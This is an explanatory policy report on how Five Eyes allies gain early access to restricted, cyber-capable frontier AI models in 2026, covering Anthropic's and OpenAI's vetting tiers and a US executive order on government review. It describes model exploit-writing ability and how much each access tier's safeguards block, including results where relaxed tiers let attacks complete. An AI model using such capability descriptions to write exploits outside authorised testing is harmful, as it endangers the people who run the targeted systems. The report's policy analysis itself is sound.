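# Allied first access to restricted frontier AI models: the Five Eyes and how first-use rights could work

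## What restricted AI models are and what allies mean by access

A restricted AI model is one that its developer or a government makes available only to approved users. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages as early as 2019 out of concern about disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. In 2026, the newest models were good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that their makers, and then the US government, began to choose who could use them. The two companies most involved, Anthropic and OpenAI, are American. US allies, above all Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have since sought early or guaranteed access. Those four countries and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

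"Frontier model" has no settled definition, but it usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Inside Privacy's *Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issue statement regarding AI-related shifts in cybersecurity risks*, a law firm's note, uses the phrase more narrowly for the latest generation of models, which can identify and exploit security vulnerabilities. That sense fits most of the 2026 debate. The US government has its own category, the "covered frontier model", from an executive order of 2 June 2026. Three US agencies set the threshold through a classified benchmarking process, as the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains, so an allied government cannot tell from public documents whether a given model is above it.

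### Why Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme through which selected organisations could use the model for defensive work. The company said it was worried because the model outperformed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and similar abilities would soon spread to people with worse intentions.

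Anthropic's security researchers made the technical case in a companion post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that nobody had previously discovered, in every major operating system and web browser. They also compared its ability to write exploits, working code that uses a flaw to break in, with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier model had turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the experiment was rerun. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later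 named this ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its claims. His objection has some force on finding vulnerabilities, since Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that Opus 4.6 found serious ones almost everywhere they looked. It is weaker against the claim about exploits, where the measured gap was very large and where most of the danger of a general release lay.

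### What an early start is worth

Defenders have more to do than attackers. Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, the software's maintainer has to write a fix, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. If both sides receive the same tool on the same day, the attacker will often finish first. If defenders get the tool first, they can fix some of the flaws before attackers can use it to look for them.

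That period lasts until competitors have similar models. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many other companies would have models of the same class in 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

However, attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public catalogue number of a known flaw and a pointer to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote the exploit without further help. The same job had taken skilled researchers days to weeks. An organisation that installs updates slowly may therefore be in more danger after a fix comes out than before, whether or not it has access to the model.

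Early results suggest that progress is limited by how quickly flaws are repaired rather than how quickly they are found. According to Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (2026), by 22 May the company had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) counted 202 entries marked as fixed in the company's public ledger about five months into the programme, compared with Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings. Garrity, who works for a security vendor, noted that Anthropic's own dashboard gave a higher figure of 421. Both figures are under 2% of the total, although the total includes minor flaws and many findings that no person had yet checked.

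Organisations that own their code did better. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. An allied ministry that runs American commercial software receives the vendor's fixes through ordinary updates, so it does not need its own access to the model for that. Direct access helps most with code that no American vendor will examine, such as a country's own tax, health or defence systems, and only if the country has people ready to do the repairs.

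### Four kinds of access

Governments and companies use "access" for arrangements that have little in common. RUSI sorts them by who seeks access: governments, independent evaluators, or the defenders who fix systems. To judge what an ally has obtained, it is more useful to ask what the ally may do with the model and what control the provider keeps.

Most of that control depends on where the model runs. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who holds them can run the model without its developer. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and the user sends requests over a network. The host can record requests, block some of them, and switch the service off.

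Pre-release testing lets a government body examine a model before the public gets it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the leading allied example. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists it among the few bodies outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview by early June, and AISI published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks in April. A tester learns what upcoming models can do and can warn its own government, but it can't use them to search for vulnerabilities across the country's hospitals and power stations. When the tester works through the developer's servers, the developer can log the tests, and it can end the arrangement by not supplying the next model. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not receive the two companies' new models.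 Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, states that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after a request from the White House, and that Washington reversed its position in October.

In defensive use, vetted organisations apply the model to their own systems to scan code, simulate attacks on their networks and write patches. The user is often a company rather than a state, so a bank or an electricity supplier in an allied country may have access that its government lacks. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own service and three cloud platforms, all of them hosted. *Section 3*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the developer's safety document), describes automated classifiers that monitor what users do with it. Under the tiers Anthropic introduced in October,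 approved security teams get versions that block fewer requests. The provider can log this work and close the account, but none of Anthropic's three Glasswing posts states how long the company keeps logs or on what grounds it would withdraw access.

Most customers of an AI company have access for general government or commercial use. An allied ministry or firm could use the model for any lawful purpose, from drafting to software development, with the standard safeguards switched on. Logging and blocking work as they do for vetted defenders. The distinctive risk is that a whole class of users can lose access at once for reasons unrelated to their conduct. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model meant for general use. Three days later, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from it, and the company suspended the model for all customers. RUSI reads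 the episode as showing that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes.

Possessing the weights is a different kind of access. An ally that held them could run the model on its own machines, including secret ones, alter it, and remove its safeguards, all without the developer seeing. A contract might forbid some uses or require the ally to delete its copy, but the developer would have no technical means of enforcing either term. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* similarly describes capabilities already in public circulation as "downloadable and impossible to recall". Each additional copy is also another that a spy or thief could take. Possession would protect an ally from being cut off from the model it had, but the ally would need a new agreement to get the next one.

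### The Five Eyes and the statement of 22 June 2026

The Five Eyes began as an arrangement for sharing signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from intercepted communications. Britain and the United States formalised their wartime cooperation in the UKUSA agreement of 1946, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined in the following decade. The members' cyber security agencies now also share threat information and issue joint guidance to companies, as the law firm Alston & Bird describes. Each member licenses exports and regulates trade under its own law, and the partnership does neither. A US bill reported in DefenseScoop's *New legislation seeks to help Five Eyes alliance jointly accelerate artificial intelligence* (2023) would have kept export controls national even for joint military AI projects, with technical data subject only to the controls of the country that produced it. The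 US government and the company would therefore decide whether Australians could use an American model before other foreigners, even though Australia is a Five Eyes member.

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. Six officials signed it, two of them American. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* describes the signatories as signals intelligence agencies, which is true of all but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body.

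The agencies expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and to transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They argued that AI makes attacks easier and shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Their advice to boards and executives was mostly familiar: expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They also urged organisations to defend themselves with AI, because adversaries already use it.

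The statement does not name a model or company, give evidence for its forecast, or specify what will happen within months. Some press reports supplied the missing event. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, wrote that the agencies had said seriously harmful models were months from public availability, but that claim does not appear in their text. The agencies also did not mention access to restricted models, although they published the statement ten days after one member government had barred citizens of the other four from accessing two of them. The statement supports the view that all five governments regarded the threat as urgent, but not that they had agreed to share the tools.

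### Priority access and first-use rights

Priority access means an earlier place in the queue for a model, without an enforceable entitlement. A first-use right is an entitlement to use a restricted model before other users. The difference becomes apparent only when the company or the US government refuses to provide the model. A country with a first-use right can then point to a text that obliges the refusing party to provide it, whereas a country with priority access can only complain.

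No published text appears to give the Five Eyes countries a first-use right. The nearest wording is in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), which records that their security ministers committed in Sydney in August to "enabling timely access to frontier models". The commitment sets no date or order of access. Even the US government's early access to new models under the June executive order is voluntary for the companies, so it counts as priority access on these definitions, though RUSI observes that Washington can also compel what companies now volunteer. The kind of access also matters, because early testing does not guarantee continued use. Britain was among the first to test Mythos Preview, but two months later British customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

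The main events of 2026 ran as follows:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations.
- 2 June: President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models; Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" that month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.
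- 22 June: The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their joint warning.
- 26 June: OpenAI kept the early release of a new model inside the United States (Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) carried the news), then set its public release for 9 July.
- 25–26 August: Five Eyes security ministers met in Sydney.
- 25 September to 11 October: Reports emerged that AISI would lose early access to new models; the White House then reversed the block, as Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported.
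- 6 October: Anthropic opened three tiers of access for approved security teams. It later brought a newer restricted model into the same programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

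## How AI companies admit allied users to restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen, while OpenAI made a safeguarded version of its own model widely available and offered a more permissive version to defenders who passed its vetting. Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach in October, when it let security teams and individual researchers apply for access to its restricted models.

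### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first access programme for Mythos, began with about 50 partners. Most were US companies, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). In May, Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* reported that no EU government or company seemed to have access to Mythos.

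Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent the first two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The company was still working on a formal process for deciding who would get its less restricted models.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The one test it said they had all met was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet security requirements before it could use the model, but the announcement did not list them.

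That test favours companies whose software runs in many countries. New Zealand has about five million people, so an attack on its electricity grid could not directly affect 100 million. A New Zealand organisation would need another claim, such as that foreign governments or companies rely on its code. However, Anthropic gave the figure as an estimate for most partners and did not call it a minimum.

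The Financial Times reported who the new partners were, but its account is thinly sourced. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a TechCrunch summary that names 14 countries, including Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and attributes the list to one person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), also citing the Financial Times, adds that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, received access. Anthropic's announcement names none of these countries or bodies.

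If the reports are right, at least one organisation in every Five Eyes country had some form of access by early June. The reports do not show that all four allied governments had access, or that Anthropic admitted the Five Eyes as a group. Axios put the total at more than 200 "companies and governments" without naming the governments. The order of entry also does not suggest that Five Eyes membership counted for much. Australia, Canada and New Zealand appear in the same June group as India, Japan and Switzerland, about two months after the first American partners. Britain's AISI had access earlier, but for testing.

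A week after the expansion, Anthropic offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic described it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, and planned to deploy it "in collaboration with the US government". The export-control directive of 12 June interrupted that plan. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to a Nextgov/FCW report that GovConWire relayed.

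At the end of June, the US government let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). The next version, Mythos 5.1, came out in September, but only some vetted US organisations could use it until October, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum (Park, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*, 2026). If that is correct, allied members of Glasswing spent those weeks at least one version behind some of their American counterparts.

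Anthropic also opened an indirect route in August, when it let customers on its Enterprise plan run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers do not prompt Mythos directly, so a malicious user cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic planned similar arrangements with other security vendors. This kind of access may be enough for an allied company that only wants its own code checked, but it is much less useful to a team that has to find out whether an attacker could get through a live network.

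### The three tiers since October 2026

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. The safeguards block less in each higher tier. Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, gives the current terms.

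| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
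| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |
| US government takes part in review | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, for every application |

An administrator applies through an online portal. The organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and attests that it has certain controls. The administrator may also have to show a passport, national identity card or similar document. For Defense Access, the main control is multi-factor login, which must be phishing-resistant from 15 December. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks, devices the organisation controls, and limits on outbound network traffic.

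Red Team applicants must then prove that they are real testers. A penetration-testing firm can show an industry accreditation, such as CHECK, a British government scheme on Anthropic's list. A government red team must instead name the team and its lead, give its approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide one proof of skill, such as a professional certification or a redacted test report. The terms do not reserve this route for American government teams.

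The user caps are less restrictive than they look, because one person can review a lot of code with these models. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that one analyst at Booz Allen, a consultancy and Glasswing member, used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days. Booz Allen said the work would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

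Anthropic also tested how much its safeguards block in each tier, using CyScenarioBench, an evaluation of multi-stage attacks. Todd reported the results in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. With the safeguards for the general public, the model never got past the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 of 50 trials. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Red Team members still face real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware or damaging physical systems.

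Red Team Access is probably a better option than the top tier for an allied government that wants to test its own networks. It performed no worse on attacks in this evaluation, and the published terms do not require applications to go through the US government.

Allied governments' eligibility for Specialized Access is less clear. Anthropic's October comparison table, in Park's Korean translation, listed them among the intended users. The current terms do not mention allied governments, and they require an applicant to show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfer networks and to detail what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Being an allied government is therefore not enough to qualify. The US government then takes part in reviewing the applicant, and Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters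 story, describes Anthropic and the government as vetting each member together.

Organisations already in Glasswing, including any allied companies admitted in June, moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic might turn down an applicant because of the applicant's legal and regulatory environment, the risk that advanced capabilities could end up elsewhere, or the risk that someone could compel access. The company would also be more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

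That last criterion could count against some of the most obvious Five Eyes applicants, the allied cyber security centres, because they belong to signals intelligence agencies. But the criterion calls for caution rather than a ban, and Booz Allen does a great deal of work for the US military and intelligence agencies. The December version of the terms omits the list, and it is unclear whether Anthropic dropped the criteria or only stopped publishing them.

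A national cyber agency may first be limited by the scope of its approval, which by default covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Work for customers needs a separate approval, usually as a managed service, in which the organisation's staff operate the model and hand over only finished reports or patches. Anthropic wrote this rule with commercial security firms in mind. An agency that wanted to scan its country's hospital systems would apparently need this separate approval too, or each hospital could apply for Defense Access itself.

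Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks and election interference. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. In its developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

### The terms for Claude Mythos 5.2

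Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and cyber defenders in all three tiers can use it. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards. Prices start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Life scientists can apply through a separate programme.

By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. An allied ministry's prompts may contain source code and details of unfixed flaws, so the ministry must be willing to leave that material with an American company for a month. Customers who already have an exemption can keep it. Anthropic is also building a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would run its automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, but it was not yet generally available in early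 December.

Allied users who receive a new version late have to work with a measurably weaker model until it arrives. In Anthropic's own comparisons, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, the scores were 89.6% and 78.3%. These results give some idea of what those users lose, but they don't measure how many more flaws a team would find in practice.

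On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector security teams in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. GovCloud is the first cloud region where approved customers can use a Mythos model on material covered by ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. Allied defence ministries also hold such material because they buy American weapons, but Anthropic announced the service only for US teams.

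### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI vets users through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and relaxes the safeguards for those it approves. In April 2026 the company demonstrated a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to about 50 federal cyber defence staff in Washington. It began briefing the other Five Eyes members the same week, "to get them vetted and signed up", according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*.

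The briefings are the clearest sign that a company treated the Five Eyes as a group, but they only invited the governments to apply. A source told Axios that even US government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. The Axios story mentions no quicker route for allies and does not report whether any of the four allied governments completed the process.

On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access to its next generation of models. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also permits authorised penetration testing. OpenAI verified this group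 more strictly and controlled their accounts more closely.

The post illustrates the difference with a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the standard version declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions of React. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit. When asked to run the exploit against a live target, the version for vetted defenders refused, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it successfully on a practice system.

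OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. An allied defender with ordinary vetted access therefore lost little by not having GPT-5.5-Cyber, unless its work included simulated attacks.

OpenAI's safeguards still block stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on stronger account security, while organisations could instead attest that their staff log in with a phishing-resistant method. The post mentions monitoring for misuse but gives no procedure for ending a user's access.

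OpenAI offered European partners access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. The European Commission welcomed the decision, according to a CNBC report summarised by Tech Brew. A Commission spokesperson said that talks with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage". Tech Brew suspected that OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic motivated the offer as much as diplomacy did.

The offer was for vetted defenders in Europe, and nothing in the report suggests that the EU obtained a guarantee or priority over other customers. The offer came within weeks of the Five Eyes briefings, so any head start the Five Eyes had with OpenAI was short.

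OpenAI has since developed GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic includes in its benchmark comparison for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI may have changed the May conditions for the newer model. According to Park, Google also gave selected cyber defence organisations access to its Gemini 4 Argon model before the general release, through the Fairwind Program.

### Memoranda between companies and governments

Some allied governments have also signed memoranda of understanding with AI companies. These normally record what the two sides intend to do together, such as sharing research or evaluating models, and are not legally binding. Anthropic has one with the Australian government on AI safety and research. That memorandum may help Australian officials learn earlier what new models can do and whom to ask about them.

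It does not appear to have brought Australia early use of Mythos. Reports mention Australian organisations only as part of the June expansion, alongside organisations from about a dozen other countries. A more specific promise would have had limited value, because after the directive of 12 June Anthropic could not lawfully have provided Mythos 5 to the Australian government, whatever the two had signed.

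## How the US government reviews models and picks early users

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a process for the US government to examine the most capable AI models and help choose who uses them first. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up three pages in the Federal Register and does not mention allies. Officials wrote the detailed rules over the next two months but did not publish them, so outsiders have had to infer how the process works from the order, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 that summer, and what people briefed on the rules told reporters.

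### The steps in the June order

A model's review starts with a test of its cyber capabilities. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser and others. This step considers only cyber capabilities, so under the order's text a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered.

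*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, treats the decision to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI as significant. That decision could be convenient for the Five Eyes, because the NSA already exchanges secrets with its counterparts in the other four countries. However, the order provides for sharing the assessments only with AI developers and researchers.

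Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer that wants to know whether its new model is covered has to ask the government. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, tells companies with strong cyber models to expect that conversation. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

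In the order, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", though news reports, including O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, often describe them as coming before public release. The developer and the government together select these partners, who get the model early "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order does not define a trusted partner, require one to be American, or limit how long partners may have the model before everyone else.

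An ally on the partner list would therefore get the model after the US government, possibly a month after. An ally not on the list would also have to wait until the partners' head start ended. An ally could start at the same time as the US government only if a developer gave it access separately.

The order focuses mainly on American users. Another section directs the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It contains nothing similar for foreign governments.

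The last step is general release, and the developer decides when that happens. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, another law firm's note, emphasises that the government has no veto. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the United States, so it can give an ally priority access at most, not a first-use right. An ally could become a trusted partner without any change to the order, but if officials later dropped it from the list, the ally could not use the order to challenge them in court.

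### Why companies might comply anyway

The legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used this order to impose a permit system, because the order invokes no statute that would support one. It expects that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That could help a company that is willing to sue, but a company that agrees to an informal request gives up its chance to object, and there may be no formal decision for a court to review.

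Companies have several reasons to agree. The disclaimer about licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Those include the Commerce Department's export controls, which it used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls this use of export controls an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model.

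The government is also a large customer. WilmerHale expects the order's voluntary provisions may turn into procurement standards, contract terms and guidance for regulated industries. Ropes & Gray warns that the review period, the partner tier and the clearinghouse for software flaws could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". A developer that skipped the review might then find it harder to sell to federal agencies, even though it had broken no law.

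The scheme has critics on the right as well as the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from a right-leaning think tank, calls it a de facto licensing or preapproval regime. Its author had made that argument when Trump signed the order, and considered it proven by 26 June, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

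GPT-5.6 was the first model that the US government asked an American company to restrict before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and officials wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted confirmation that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

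OpenAI's own results are partly consistent with the comparison to Mythos. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

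On 26 June, OpenAI let a few trusted partners preview the models and said that the government knew which ones were taking part. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. O'Brien, for the Associated Press, also wrote that the administration had to approve customers. OpenAI's statement is consistent with these reports, but it confirms only that the company told the government who the partners were.

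OpenAI admitted only American partners, which the Foundation for American Innovation described as "a small set of US companies". OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why it had left out foreign partners, but it wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from groups including cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". It called the preview a "short-term step" and expected broader availability within weeks.

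The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI's involvement was slightly surprising because the order does not mention it, although it gives a consulting role to the standards institute that houses CAISI. An outside lawyer quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* had also wondered whether the administration was reducing CAISI's role. The GPT-5.6 review suggests that officials still relied on CAISI's testers when they had a model to assess.

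Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that the models would go on general release on 9 July. The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (2026) reported the company as saying that preview access was "expanding globally starting now". The article is not very careful, since it dates the start of the restrictions to mid-June, but it was reporting an announcement from the night before. If it is right, the first foreign users got access about 11 days after the first American partners and two days before everyone else.

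The expansion was apparently part of the general rollout. The News International mentions no separate stage for allied governments and no advantage for the Five Eyes over other countries. An Australian bank would have had to wait for the same announcement as a Brazilian one. The delay was short, but nobody outside the talks could have known on 26 June how long it would be.

OpenAI and the White House described the outcome differently. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The official's account matches the text of the order, but it is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's delay, since the company had planned an open launch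 and said it did not favour a staggered one.

This does not prove that OpenAI feared being treated like Anthropic. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, which he did not specify, and that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next review to go more smoothly.

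GPT-5.6 was an imperfect trial of the order because officials were still writing the rules. Under the order, the government reviews a model before partners get access to it. Officials saw GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch, but some of the testing took place while partners were already using the model.

### The cybersecurity clearinghouse

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The order had called for the Treasury to form it within 30 days, with the NSA, CISA and ONCD. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which flaws to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

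The clearinghouse could become important for allied access if it also decides who may use new models. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that it would put the White House in charge of approving which companies get access. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story, adds that future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner, also citing an anonymous source. The White House denied that it approves releases.

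The order gives the clearinghouse no such role. Later events also only partly match the anonymous account. Since October, Anthropic's published terms have mentioned US government review only for its top tier, so most security teams, including allied ones, can apparently apply without Washington's involvement. CNBC's sources may have been describing the first weeks after a new model appears, when the government's influence seems greatest.

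The clearinghouse has no power over access, but it will collect information that allies want. The order names no foreign participants, so an allied cyber agency would presumably hear about serious flaws through its existing links with the NSA and CISA, or when the vendor released a patch.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August. White House staff went through it with invited companies on 4 August, and several people briefed on those meetings described the contents in Axios' *Scoop*:

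- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are outside the framework, which also states that it does not restrict them once they are out.
- During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments. Only some employees may use them, and detailed logs record who does.
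- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single office.

These reports are second-hand and do not fully match the order. The order bases designation on cyber capabilities alone, whereas "national security risks" could also include dangers such as biological weapons. The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models. The people who briefed Axios may have simplified the definition, or the framework may use the NSA's benchmarks as one part of a broader test.

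The framework excludes open models, which limits what it can control. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported this exemption. Allies can download an open model as soon as Americans can. CNBC reported in July that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. If open models are that close behind, holding back only closed ones gives trusted partners a shorter head start.

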